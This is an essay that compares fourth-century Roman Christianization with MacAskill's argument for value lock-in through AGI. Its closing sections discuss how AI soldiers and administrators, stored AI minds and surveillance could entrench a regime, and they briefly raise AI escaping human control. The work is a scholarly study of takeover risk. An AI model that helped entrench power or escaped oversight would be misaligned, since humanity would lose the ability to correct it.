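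Some of Julian's difficulties came from weak public support for the old cults. In his satire on the people of Antioch, he recalled going to the temple of Apollo outside the city for its annual festival. He expected a procession with animals for sacrifice, but found one priest with a goose he had brought from home. If a letter attributed to Julian is genuine, he thought the old cults needed to copy the Church's organization to survive, and he urged pagan priests to set up hostels for the poor because Christians were feeding pagan beggars as well as their own.

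Julian invaded Persia and died there of a spear wound in June 363, aged about 32 and without an heir. The army's leaders chose Jovian, a Christian, to succeed him. Libanius says that sacrifice remained lawful for some time afterwards, so Julian's reversal of Christianization did not end at once, but later emperors undid it.

Julian's failure is weak evidence that Christianity was already irreversible. The army accepted a pagan emperor in 361 and a Christian one in 363, and each changed official policy within months. Constantine had supported the Church for 25 years and his sons for another 24, while Julian had about 20 months to undo their work. Christians who lived through his reign took the danger seriously. In his *First Invective Against Julian*, Gregory of Nazianzus called on all nations to hear of "the putting down of the tyrant", which he credited to the angels.

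Julian's attempt to revive pagan worship ended when it did because he died early. When he attended the annual festival of Apollo near Antioch, the only offering was a goose that the priest had brought from home. This suggests that, even with thirty more years, he would have struggled to revive public enthusiasm in the big eastern cities. The most likely result of a long reign was probably an empire of competing religions, with a well-organized Church as one of them. Although the Church was entrenched by 363, its monopoly was not yet secure.

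### Did conduct change?

A society can change its religion without changing its values. The historian E. A. Judge once planned to study how far conversion had changed Rome, according to Letteney (2023) in *Christianizing Knowledge, or a Beginning of Late Antiquity*. His mentor, A. H. M. Jones, had already looked into the question and replied that it had made no difference.

MacMullen took up Judge's question in "What Difference Did Christianity Make?" (1986). Into the Clarities' *Ramsay MacMullen on Christianization, Part I* describes his method. He studied the years from 312 to about 410 and disregarded sermons unless he could show that people acted on them. He counted conduct as evidence of Christian influence only if it went against accepted standards. He examined slavery, sex, public shows, judicial punishment and corruption. In Ehrman's summary, Christianity made no difference to slavery,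 sex or public shows, and punishments became crueller.

Slavery fits this verdict best. Bishops ransomed captives, and Constantine let masters free their slaves in church, but Cooper notes that clergy went on owning slaves. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick credited Christianity with an "immediate moral mitigation of slavery". The easier route to freedom gives his claim some support, but it left slavery itself in place.

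Constantine acted against infanticide. In 315 he offered food and clothing to parents in Italy who were too poor to raise a child, and he later ordered similar help in Africa so that families would not have to sell their children. But in 331 he let anyone who picked up an abandoned baby raise it as a slave. Valentinian I made killing an infant a capital crime in 374. There are no figures to show whether fewer babies died.

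Gladiatorial combat continued long after Constantine prohibited it. In 325 he declared that "bloody spectacles" did not suit a time of peace (translation in COJS's *Codex Theodosianus*), and he sent convicts to the mines instead of making them fight. About ten years later he allowed the Italian town of Hispellum to hold a gladiatorial show. Gladiators fought at Rome into the early fifth century, and wild-beast shows continued after that.

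On sex, Kyle Harper's *From Shame to Sin* (2013) makes a strong case against MacMullen. Harper argues that Romans judged a sexual act largely by the rank of the people involved. A respectable man disgraced himself by sleeping with another man's wife, but not with a slave or a prostitute. Christian preachers called all sex outside marriage a sin, whoever committed it. In 428 Theodosius II forbade fathers and slave owners to force women into prostitution and allowed the women to appeal to a bishop. The same moral change that gave some enslaved women this protection also put other people in new danger. Justinian persecuted men for homosexual acts, which Sarris considers the first such persecution by the Roman state. Both the law and the persecution fall outside MacMullen's period.

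The clearest improvement was in poor relief. Emperors and wealthy Christians paid for hospitals and orphanages, and preachers taught that the poor as a group had a claim on everyone else. Ehrman thinks this was new, since Greek and Roman philosophers had argued against directing generosity to needy strangers. But he also notes that Theodosius and his colleagues issued laws that reduced beggars to something close to slavery.

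Christianity may have made punishment harsher. Under Constantine, a guardian who had let a girl be seduced could have molten lead poured down his throat. Morgan, in *On public brutality*, credits him with abolishing crucifixion, but Ehrman lists a law from his reign that had slaves crucified for informing on their masters, so the abolition must have come late or been incomplete. MacMullen's explanation, given in Laudator Temporis Acti's *The Infliction of Pain and the Will of God* (2017), is that Christian writers were producing detailed visions of the torments of sinners and that Christians, unlike pagans, thought religion governed all of daily life, so "threats and torture" spread to new offences. The timing fits, but MacMullen's own evidence includes Diocletian's order to burn Manichaean leaders alive, so a pagan emperor was already moving in this direction before Constantine converted.

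A. H. M. Jones argued that so little else changed because the Church was too strict, as First Things' *Failure of the Church* explains. Its standards were so high that ordinary people put off baptism until their deathbeds, and it had almost no advice for a Christian who had to be a judge or a tax collector.

Tom Holland disputes this way of measuring. In *Dominion* (2019) he argues that belief in equal human worth and the dignity of the weak came from Christianity, and that modern people who reject the religion still hold its values. Wilson, in *Christianity’s political ascent*, similarly traces Médecins Sans Frontières and the American civil rights movement to Christ rather than Cicero. A study that stops in 410 can't refute these claims. But Christians kept slaves for well over a thousand years while reading the same Gospels, so the Gospels alone cannot explain abolition.

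Even if Holland is right, he has described influence rather than lock-in, because on his account Christian ideas kept leading to new moral demands, including some that Theodosius would never have expected.

### What lasted

Christianity survived the breakup of the western empire in the fifth century. The new kings there were Christians or soon became so, and those who had inherited the creed of Constantius and Valens eventually gave it up. Brown illustrates the change with two wills. A landowner in first-century Phrygia, in Asia Minor, wanted his bequests to stand as long as "the eternal dominion of the Romans", while one in ninth-century Kent wanted his to stand "as long as baptism lasts". Christianity's survival is the best evidence for lock-in, because it shows that the religion no longer needed the state that had imposed it.

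The rise of Islam is evidence against the view that imperial power fixed Christian belief permanently. Arab armies took many of Christianity's oldest centres, conquering Syria, Palestine and Egypt in the 630s and 640s and Carthage in 698. Most Egyptians remained Christian for at least two centuries under Muslim rule, so belief did not simply follow the ruler. But Christians eventually became a minority there, and in Augustine's North Africa they almost disappeared. Given enough time, a new power with its own taxes, privileges and careers could undo what the emperors had done.

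No single church kept the monopoly that Theodosius wanted. Many Egyptian and Syrian Christians rejected the Council of Chalcedon in 451, Rome and Constantinople drifted into schism in the eleventh century, and the Reformation split the West in the sixteenth. But Copts, Orthodox, Catholics and most Protestants still hold the Nicene doctrine that Theodosius chose in 380, although the imperial institutions he used to enforce it are gone.

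Christian moral teaching has been less stable. Churches whose clergy once owned slaves now condemn slavery, and the Catholic Church no longer treats all lending at interest as a sin. It has also changed its teaching on coercion. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that people have a right to religious freedom and that no government may force them to act against their conscience in religion. By that principle, the emperor should not have taken Demophilus's churches from him.

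## What the Roman case shows about lock-in through AI

William MacAskill's main example of a state entrenching a set of values is Confucian China, not Christian Rome. He never mentions Constantine or Theodosius in the *End Notes* to the first four chapters of *What We Owe The Future*. He cites Stark's figures for the growth of Christianity there, just before a series of population statistics, so he seems to treat Christianity as a belief that gained followers faster than its rivals. He also uses the New Testament as an example, because its contents were open at first and later became very hard to change. The Codex Sinaiticus, a fourth-century Greek Bible, includes two books that today's New Testament leaves out, *Barnabas* and *The Shepherd*. Christians were still settling the contents of scripture while emperors were deciding which bishops counted as Catholic.

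In the podcast interview *Will MacAskill*, MacAskill told Patel that institutions lock in norms while they are forming, and gave the Christian church and the US Constitution as examples. He also named Jesus, Mohammed and Confucius among the people who had made an enormous and contingent difference to the long run. On this view, the decisive moment came about three centuries before the Milvian Bridge. The example in his notes of Christian rulers wiping out a rival creed is from medieval France, where a crusade and the policies of Louis IX destroyed the Cathars.

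The Chinese story starts with the Hundred Schools of Thought, a long period in which rival philosophers competed to influence rulers. The Qin dynasty burned books, executed scholars and favoured thinkers whom later writers called Legalists. The early Han court then mixed Daoist, Legalist and Confucian ideas. According to a Chinese history of the first century BC, a Confucian who insulted a Daoist classic in front of the empress dowager had to fight a boar in a pigpen.

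MacAskill follows the historian Liang Cai in questioning the usual account that the Han emperor Wudi made Confucianism the state doctrine. Cai counted six Confucians among Wudi's officials over half a century, and twelve in leading positions during the 25-year reign of a later emperor, Xuan. Cai thinks that Confucians, once they had succeeded, invented the story that their school had flourished under Wudi. Later lawyers similarly exaggerated the importance of the Roman edict of 380.

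Han rulers and their successors also attempted less than Theodosius, who tried to control worship at home as well as in public. Confucianism became the philosophy of government and public life, while Buddhism and Daoism kept a place in private religion. The Chinese case suggests that a state can entrench its values by controlling who governs, without controlling what everyone believes.

### Counting the years

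This report uses MacAskill's framework to treat the emperors' laws as lock-in, an argument he does not make himself. The framework multiplies significance, persistence and contingency. To illustrate the last two, suppose that a Christian majority has lasted 1,600 years in the European part of the old empire. Constantine's conversion accounts for 50 of those years if the same majority would have formed 50 years later without him, but for all 1,600, or 32 times as many, if it would never have formed.

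Those inputs are only illustrative, but they show why a small doubt matters. If *p* is the probability that the majority would never have formed, the expected effect is 50 + 1,550*p* years. At *p* = 10%, that is 205 years, of which 160 come from the 10% chance that the majority would never have formed. Someone who is 90% sure that Ehrman is right about Christianity's prospects should therefore still attribute most of Constantine's expected importance to the chance that Ehrman is wrong.

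Without Constantine, a Christian majority might have come later rather than never. MacAskill points out in *What We Owe the Future* that evolution can be highly contingent even when it has only one possible end point, if it takes a long time to get there. On the slower of the two growth curves for Roman Christianity, Christians reached half the population in about 459. Egyptian names suggest they were a majority roughly a century earlier, so on that curve Constantine sped up the growth in the number of Christians by about that much, though he may have changed other things as well.

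The choice of which outcome to estimate matters as much as the odds given to it, because the results of Christianization lasted for very different lengths of time. The doctrine that Theodosius backed in 380 has lasted more than 1,600 years, Egypt's Christian majority lasted at least about five centuries, and the single church he wanted for the East lasted at most about seventy years.

Significance is the hardest factor to estimate, and a low value can offset a very long duration. Slavery is a good test because it affected so many people. MacAskill's notes cite Kyle Harper's estimate that about 10% of the later empire's population was enslaved, which would be 6 million people out of 60 million. If official Christianity left that number roughly unchanged, its significance for slavery was close to zero for as long as that remained true. Its significance could still have been large for poor relief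 or the treatment of sex, where there is better evidence of change.

### What AI would add

MacAskill puts the chance of value lock-in at some point above 80%, provided civilization doesn't end first, and above 10% for this century. He does not assume that a single value system would win. His main reason is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work.

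The argument that AI could make societies stable for billions of years was once rather thin. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, admitted that its author's treatment of the idea was "pretty hand-wavy" and rested partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman 2023) later made the case at length. It argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, but it does not say that anyone is likely to build one.

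Their definition of global value lock-in requires that everyone with power hold values from a much smaller set than before and be very unlikely to adopt any others. A pagan emperor would therefore count against lock-in, while pagans worshipping at home would not. Rome is still far from meeting their standard, which covers the whole world and millions of years. The Roman case is useful because the emperors tried to entrench a religion without AI, and the reasons they fell short are on record.

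The empire's religious policy could change when a ruler died. Julian's death ended the pagan revival, and Valens's death let a Nicene take the eastern throne. AI systems would not age, and a regime could keep copies of them in many places. The copies probably matter more than the absence of ageing, since Julian and Valens both died in war, not of old age. Finnveden and colleagues also mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. However, the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

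Roman emperors depended on governors, tax-collecting landowners and generals, who had interests of their own and could obstruct them. A regime with loyal AI soldiers and administrators would need none of these people. Its designers could test the systems in thousands of simulated crises and perhaps read their reasoning directly, which no emperor could do with a governor. If AI also did most of the economy's work, the threat to stop paying tax, which reportedly protected the temples of Gaza for a while, would no longer work.

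The comparison with Rome is least direct on surveillance. Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution would need only enough surveillance to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. That is much less than Theodosius demanded of his officials in 392. A regime could leave household worship alone and remain secure, though one that cared about belief itself would have far better means of detecting it than Rome had.

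**Doctrine drifted.** The emperors could preserve the words of a creed but could not keep bishops agreed on what it required. Bishops who had the text of Nicaea in front of them still argued about *homoousios*. Digital storage solves the easier problem of copying errors, which was never the main one in the fourth century. If a regime keeps three copies of a record, and each has an independent 1% chance of corruption at a given point, a majority vote gives the wrong answer there about 0.03% of the time. More copies reduce the risk exponentially.

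*AGI and Lock-in* proposes that an institution could settle disputes over meaning by storing entire AI minds and restarting an original, unaltered version whenever a hard question came up. It would be as if Constantius had been able to wake the bishops of 325 and ask them about the formula of 359. The bishops might well have disagreed with one another, so the proposal also has many copies deliberate and vote. The paper is less confident here than elsewhere. AGI may store its values as people seem to, spread across habits and intuitions, in which case learning new facts could shift them. A sufficiently conservative regime could forbid the inquiries that cause the shift, even if that stopped progress in philosophy.

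Agreements between Roman emperors did not bind their successors. The toleration that Constantine and Licinius agreed to in 313 was gone by 392. With AGI, rivals could jointly design systems that embody a compromise and give those systems the military force to uphold it. This could entrench a tyranny shared by a few powers. The same mechanism could also have entrenched the toleration of 313, so it might protect pluralism from a future ruler like Theodosius.

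**Rome never controlled the whole world.** Julian and Valens died in foreign wars, and the empire later lost Egypt and Syria to Arab armies. Rome held at most about 30% of the world's people in AD 150, according to an estimate that MacAskill cites, and Han China held a similar share in AD 1. The two empires barely knew of each other. According to a review in Prospect, MacAskill thinks people today are in a different position because they can influence the rest of present-day civilization. A government that dominated the world would have no foreign rival like Persia, but one that controlled only a single country would face much the same danger from outsiders as Rome did.

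AI could also shorten the time available for resistance. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the historical speed, the change from the Milvian Bridge to Theodosius's death would have taken just over eight years, and Julian's reign two months. But people would not think faster, and children would not grow up sooner. It would still take a generation for families who had conformed to raise children who believed, though a regime that did not depend on belief could skip that step. MacAskill and Moorhouse want agreements to share power in place before the acceleration begins, because they doubt that anyone could arrange them afterwards.

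### Hanson and Schliesser

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill conflates two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over and suppresses all deviation. In the other, values compete and the fittest become the most common. Rome had some of both. Christians multiplied through competition before 312, without any help from the state, while the laws of 380 to 392 were an attempt at takeover. MacAskill's use of Stark concerns competition, but his most dramatic claims about AGI concern takeover. This weakens the inference from Rome to AI. To the extent that Christianity lasted because people kept choosing it, its survival is little evidence of whether a regime could impose values permanently.

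Hanson also denies that immortality makes values stable, noting that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely but often change their values. The Catholic Church fits his argument, since it has outlived the empire by centuries and now rejects the coercion that Theodosius used for its benefit. *AGI and Lock-in*, published after Hanson's review, contains a partial answer. A church has to recruit new people in every generation, whereas an institution run by AI could keep restoring its old staff. This would depend on engineering that nobody has yet demonstrated over long periods.

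Hanson thinks the takeover could happen only if a single AI very quickly outgrew everyone else, which he considers unlikely. Finnveden and colleagues' argument does not require such an AI. They assume AI of roughly human ability and suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and arm it.

The philosopher Eric Schliesser also doubts that assumption. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he remarks that it makes the danger of AGI depend on something close to world peace. Roman history offers a less peaceful route, because Constantine and Theodosius each gained control of the whole empire by winning civil wars, but their control ended at its frontier. To conquer the entire world, a power would need an overwhelming advantage over all its rivals, and Hanson's doubts about sudden leaps apply to that too. I think the route to takeover is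 the least developed part of the case, though neither critic has shown takeover to be impossible.

Schliesser mainly objects that MacAskill claims history tends to go from "early plasticity" to "later rigidity" but offers no measure of how malleable a society is. For Rome, one crude measure is how often official religious policy changed direction. In the East it did so at least five times between 311 and 381, as emperors ended the persecution, favoured the Church, adopted the creed of 359, restored the old gods under Julian and finally enforced Nicaea. From 381 until Constantinople fell in 1453, the Eastern emperors quarrelled over much else but never abandoned Christianity or the Nicene creed. This fits MacAskill's pattern, but the pattern is visible only in hindsight. As late as 386, Valentinian II still took the creed of 359 to be permanent, and nobody has a better test for whether the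 present is still malleable.

Schliesser adds that the Hundred Schools flourished during the Warring States period, when no empire controlled China. He concludes that anyone who fears rigidity should study the institutions that prevent empire and sustain diversity, instead of treating technology as the cause. He points out that writing greatly increased the variety of ideas. The history of Christianity supports his argument, since books preserved the creed but printing later helped Protestants break the Western church's monopoly. Unlike a book, AI could also act as a censor or soldier, but people would still decide whether to give it those jobs.

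Hanson also worries about the remedies. MacAskill favours a "long reflection", a secure period in which humanity debates its values before doing anything irreversible, and has suggested limiting any one country's population. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to protect such a debate could end it. Constantine called the council of Nicaea to settle a dispute, but by 359 his son was using councils to impose a formula. MacAskill told Patel that strong treaties could cover a few shared dangers, such as new weapons of mass destruction, without a world government that imposes one vision of life. Patel objected that federal governments tend to gain power whatever their constitutions say, and MacAskill agreed that this could be a worry.

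### One case, chosen because it lasted

MacAskill has become more cautious about arguments from distant history. An earlier draft of his book discussed "persistence studies", in which economists look for the effects of old events in modern data, including long-term harms from slavery. He explains in What We Owe The Future that after critics attacked the methods, he commissioned a quantitative review of some key papers and no longer felt confident enough to include the findings. He kept survey evidence that countries with a Confucian heritage still hold distinctive values, but calls it only suggestive.

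The same caution applies to some claims about Rome more than others. Historians can follow the Nicene creed from one century to the next through councils, liturgies and manuscripts, so the evidence that it persisted does not depend on a statistical correlation. Tom Holland's claim that modern ideas of human dignity descend from Christianity is harder to check, because many other things happened in between.

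In a review of *What We Owe The Future*, Kelsey Piper asks what share of the people who tried to shape the distant future succeeded, and how many founded institutions that later developed quite different values. Rome is discussed as a case of lock-in because Christianity lasted. Several other fourth-century attempts failed, including Diocletian's persecution, the toleration agreed at Milan, the creed of 359 and Julian's pagan revival. Counting Theodosius's settlement, one attempt in five lasted, and even Theodosius did not get the single obedient church he wanted. Five connected attempts in one empire cannot give a reliable success rate, but they are a better guide than the one that lasted is by itself.

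Piper also thinks that MacAskill worries about the wrong failure. He is more concerned that people will give AI bad values than that AI will escape human control, which he gives around a 3% chance of happening this century. She writes that most longtermists working on AI safety fear that developers will fail to give their systems the intended goals at all. Roman history offers little evidence about that failure. The nearest parallel is perhaps Ambrose, who used the authority of a church that emperors had enriched to make the emperor Theodosius do penance. But Ambrose was a human being, and Theodosius understood his demands and largely agreed with them.

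Resistance is easier to compare between Rome and AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes recent accounts of people gradually losing power to AI for depicting societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks the mere prospect of advanced AI could set off major conflict before the technology arrives, though he uses historical analogies only to suggest recurring patterns. In Rome, opposition often worked because the authorities needed the people who were resisting. Tenants near Hippo, for example, could threaten to leave because their landowner depended on their labour. Workers and soldiers have the same kind of leverage now, but they would lose it if AI replaced them.
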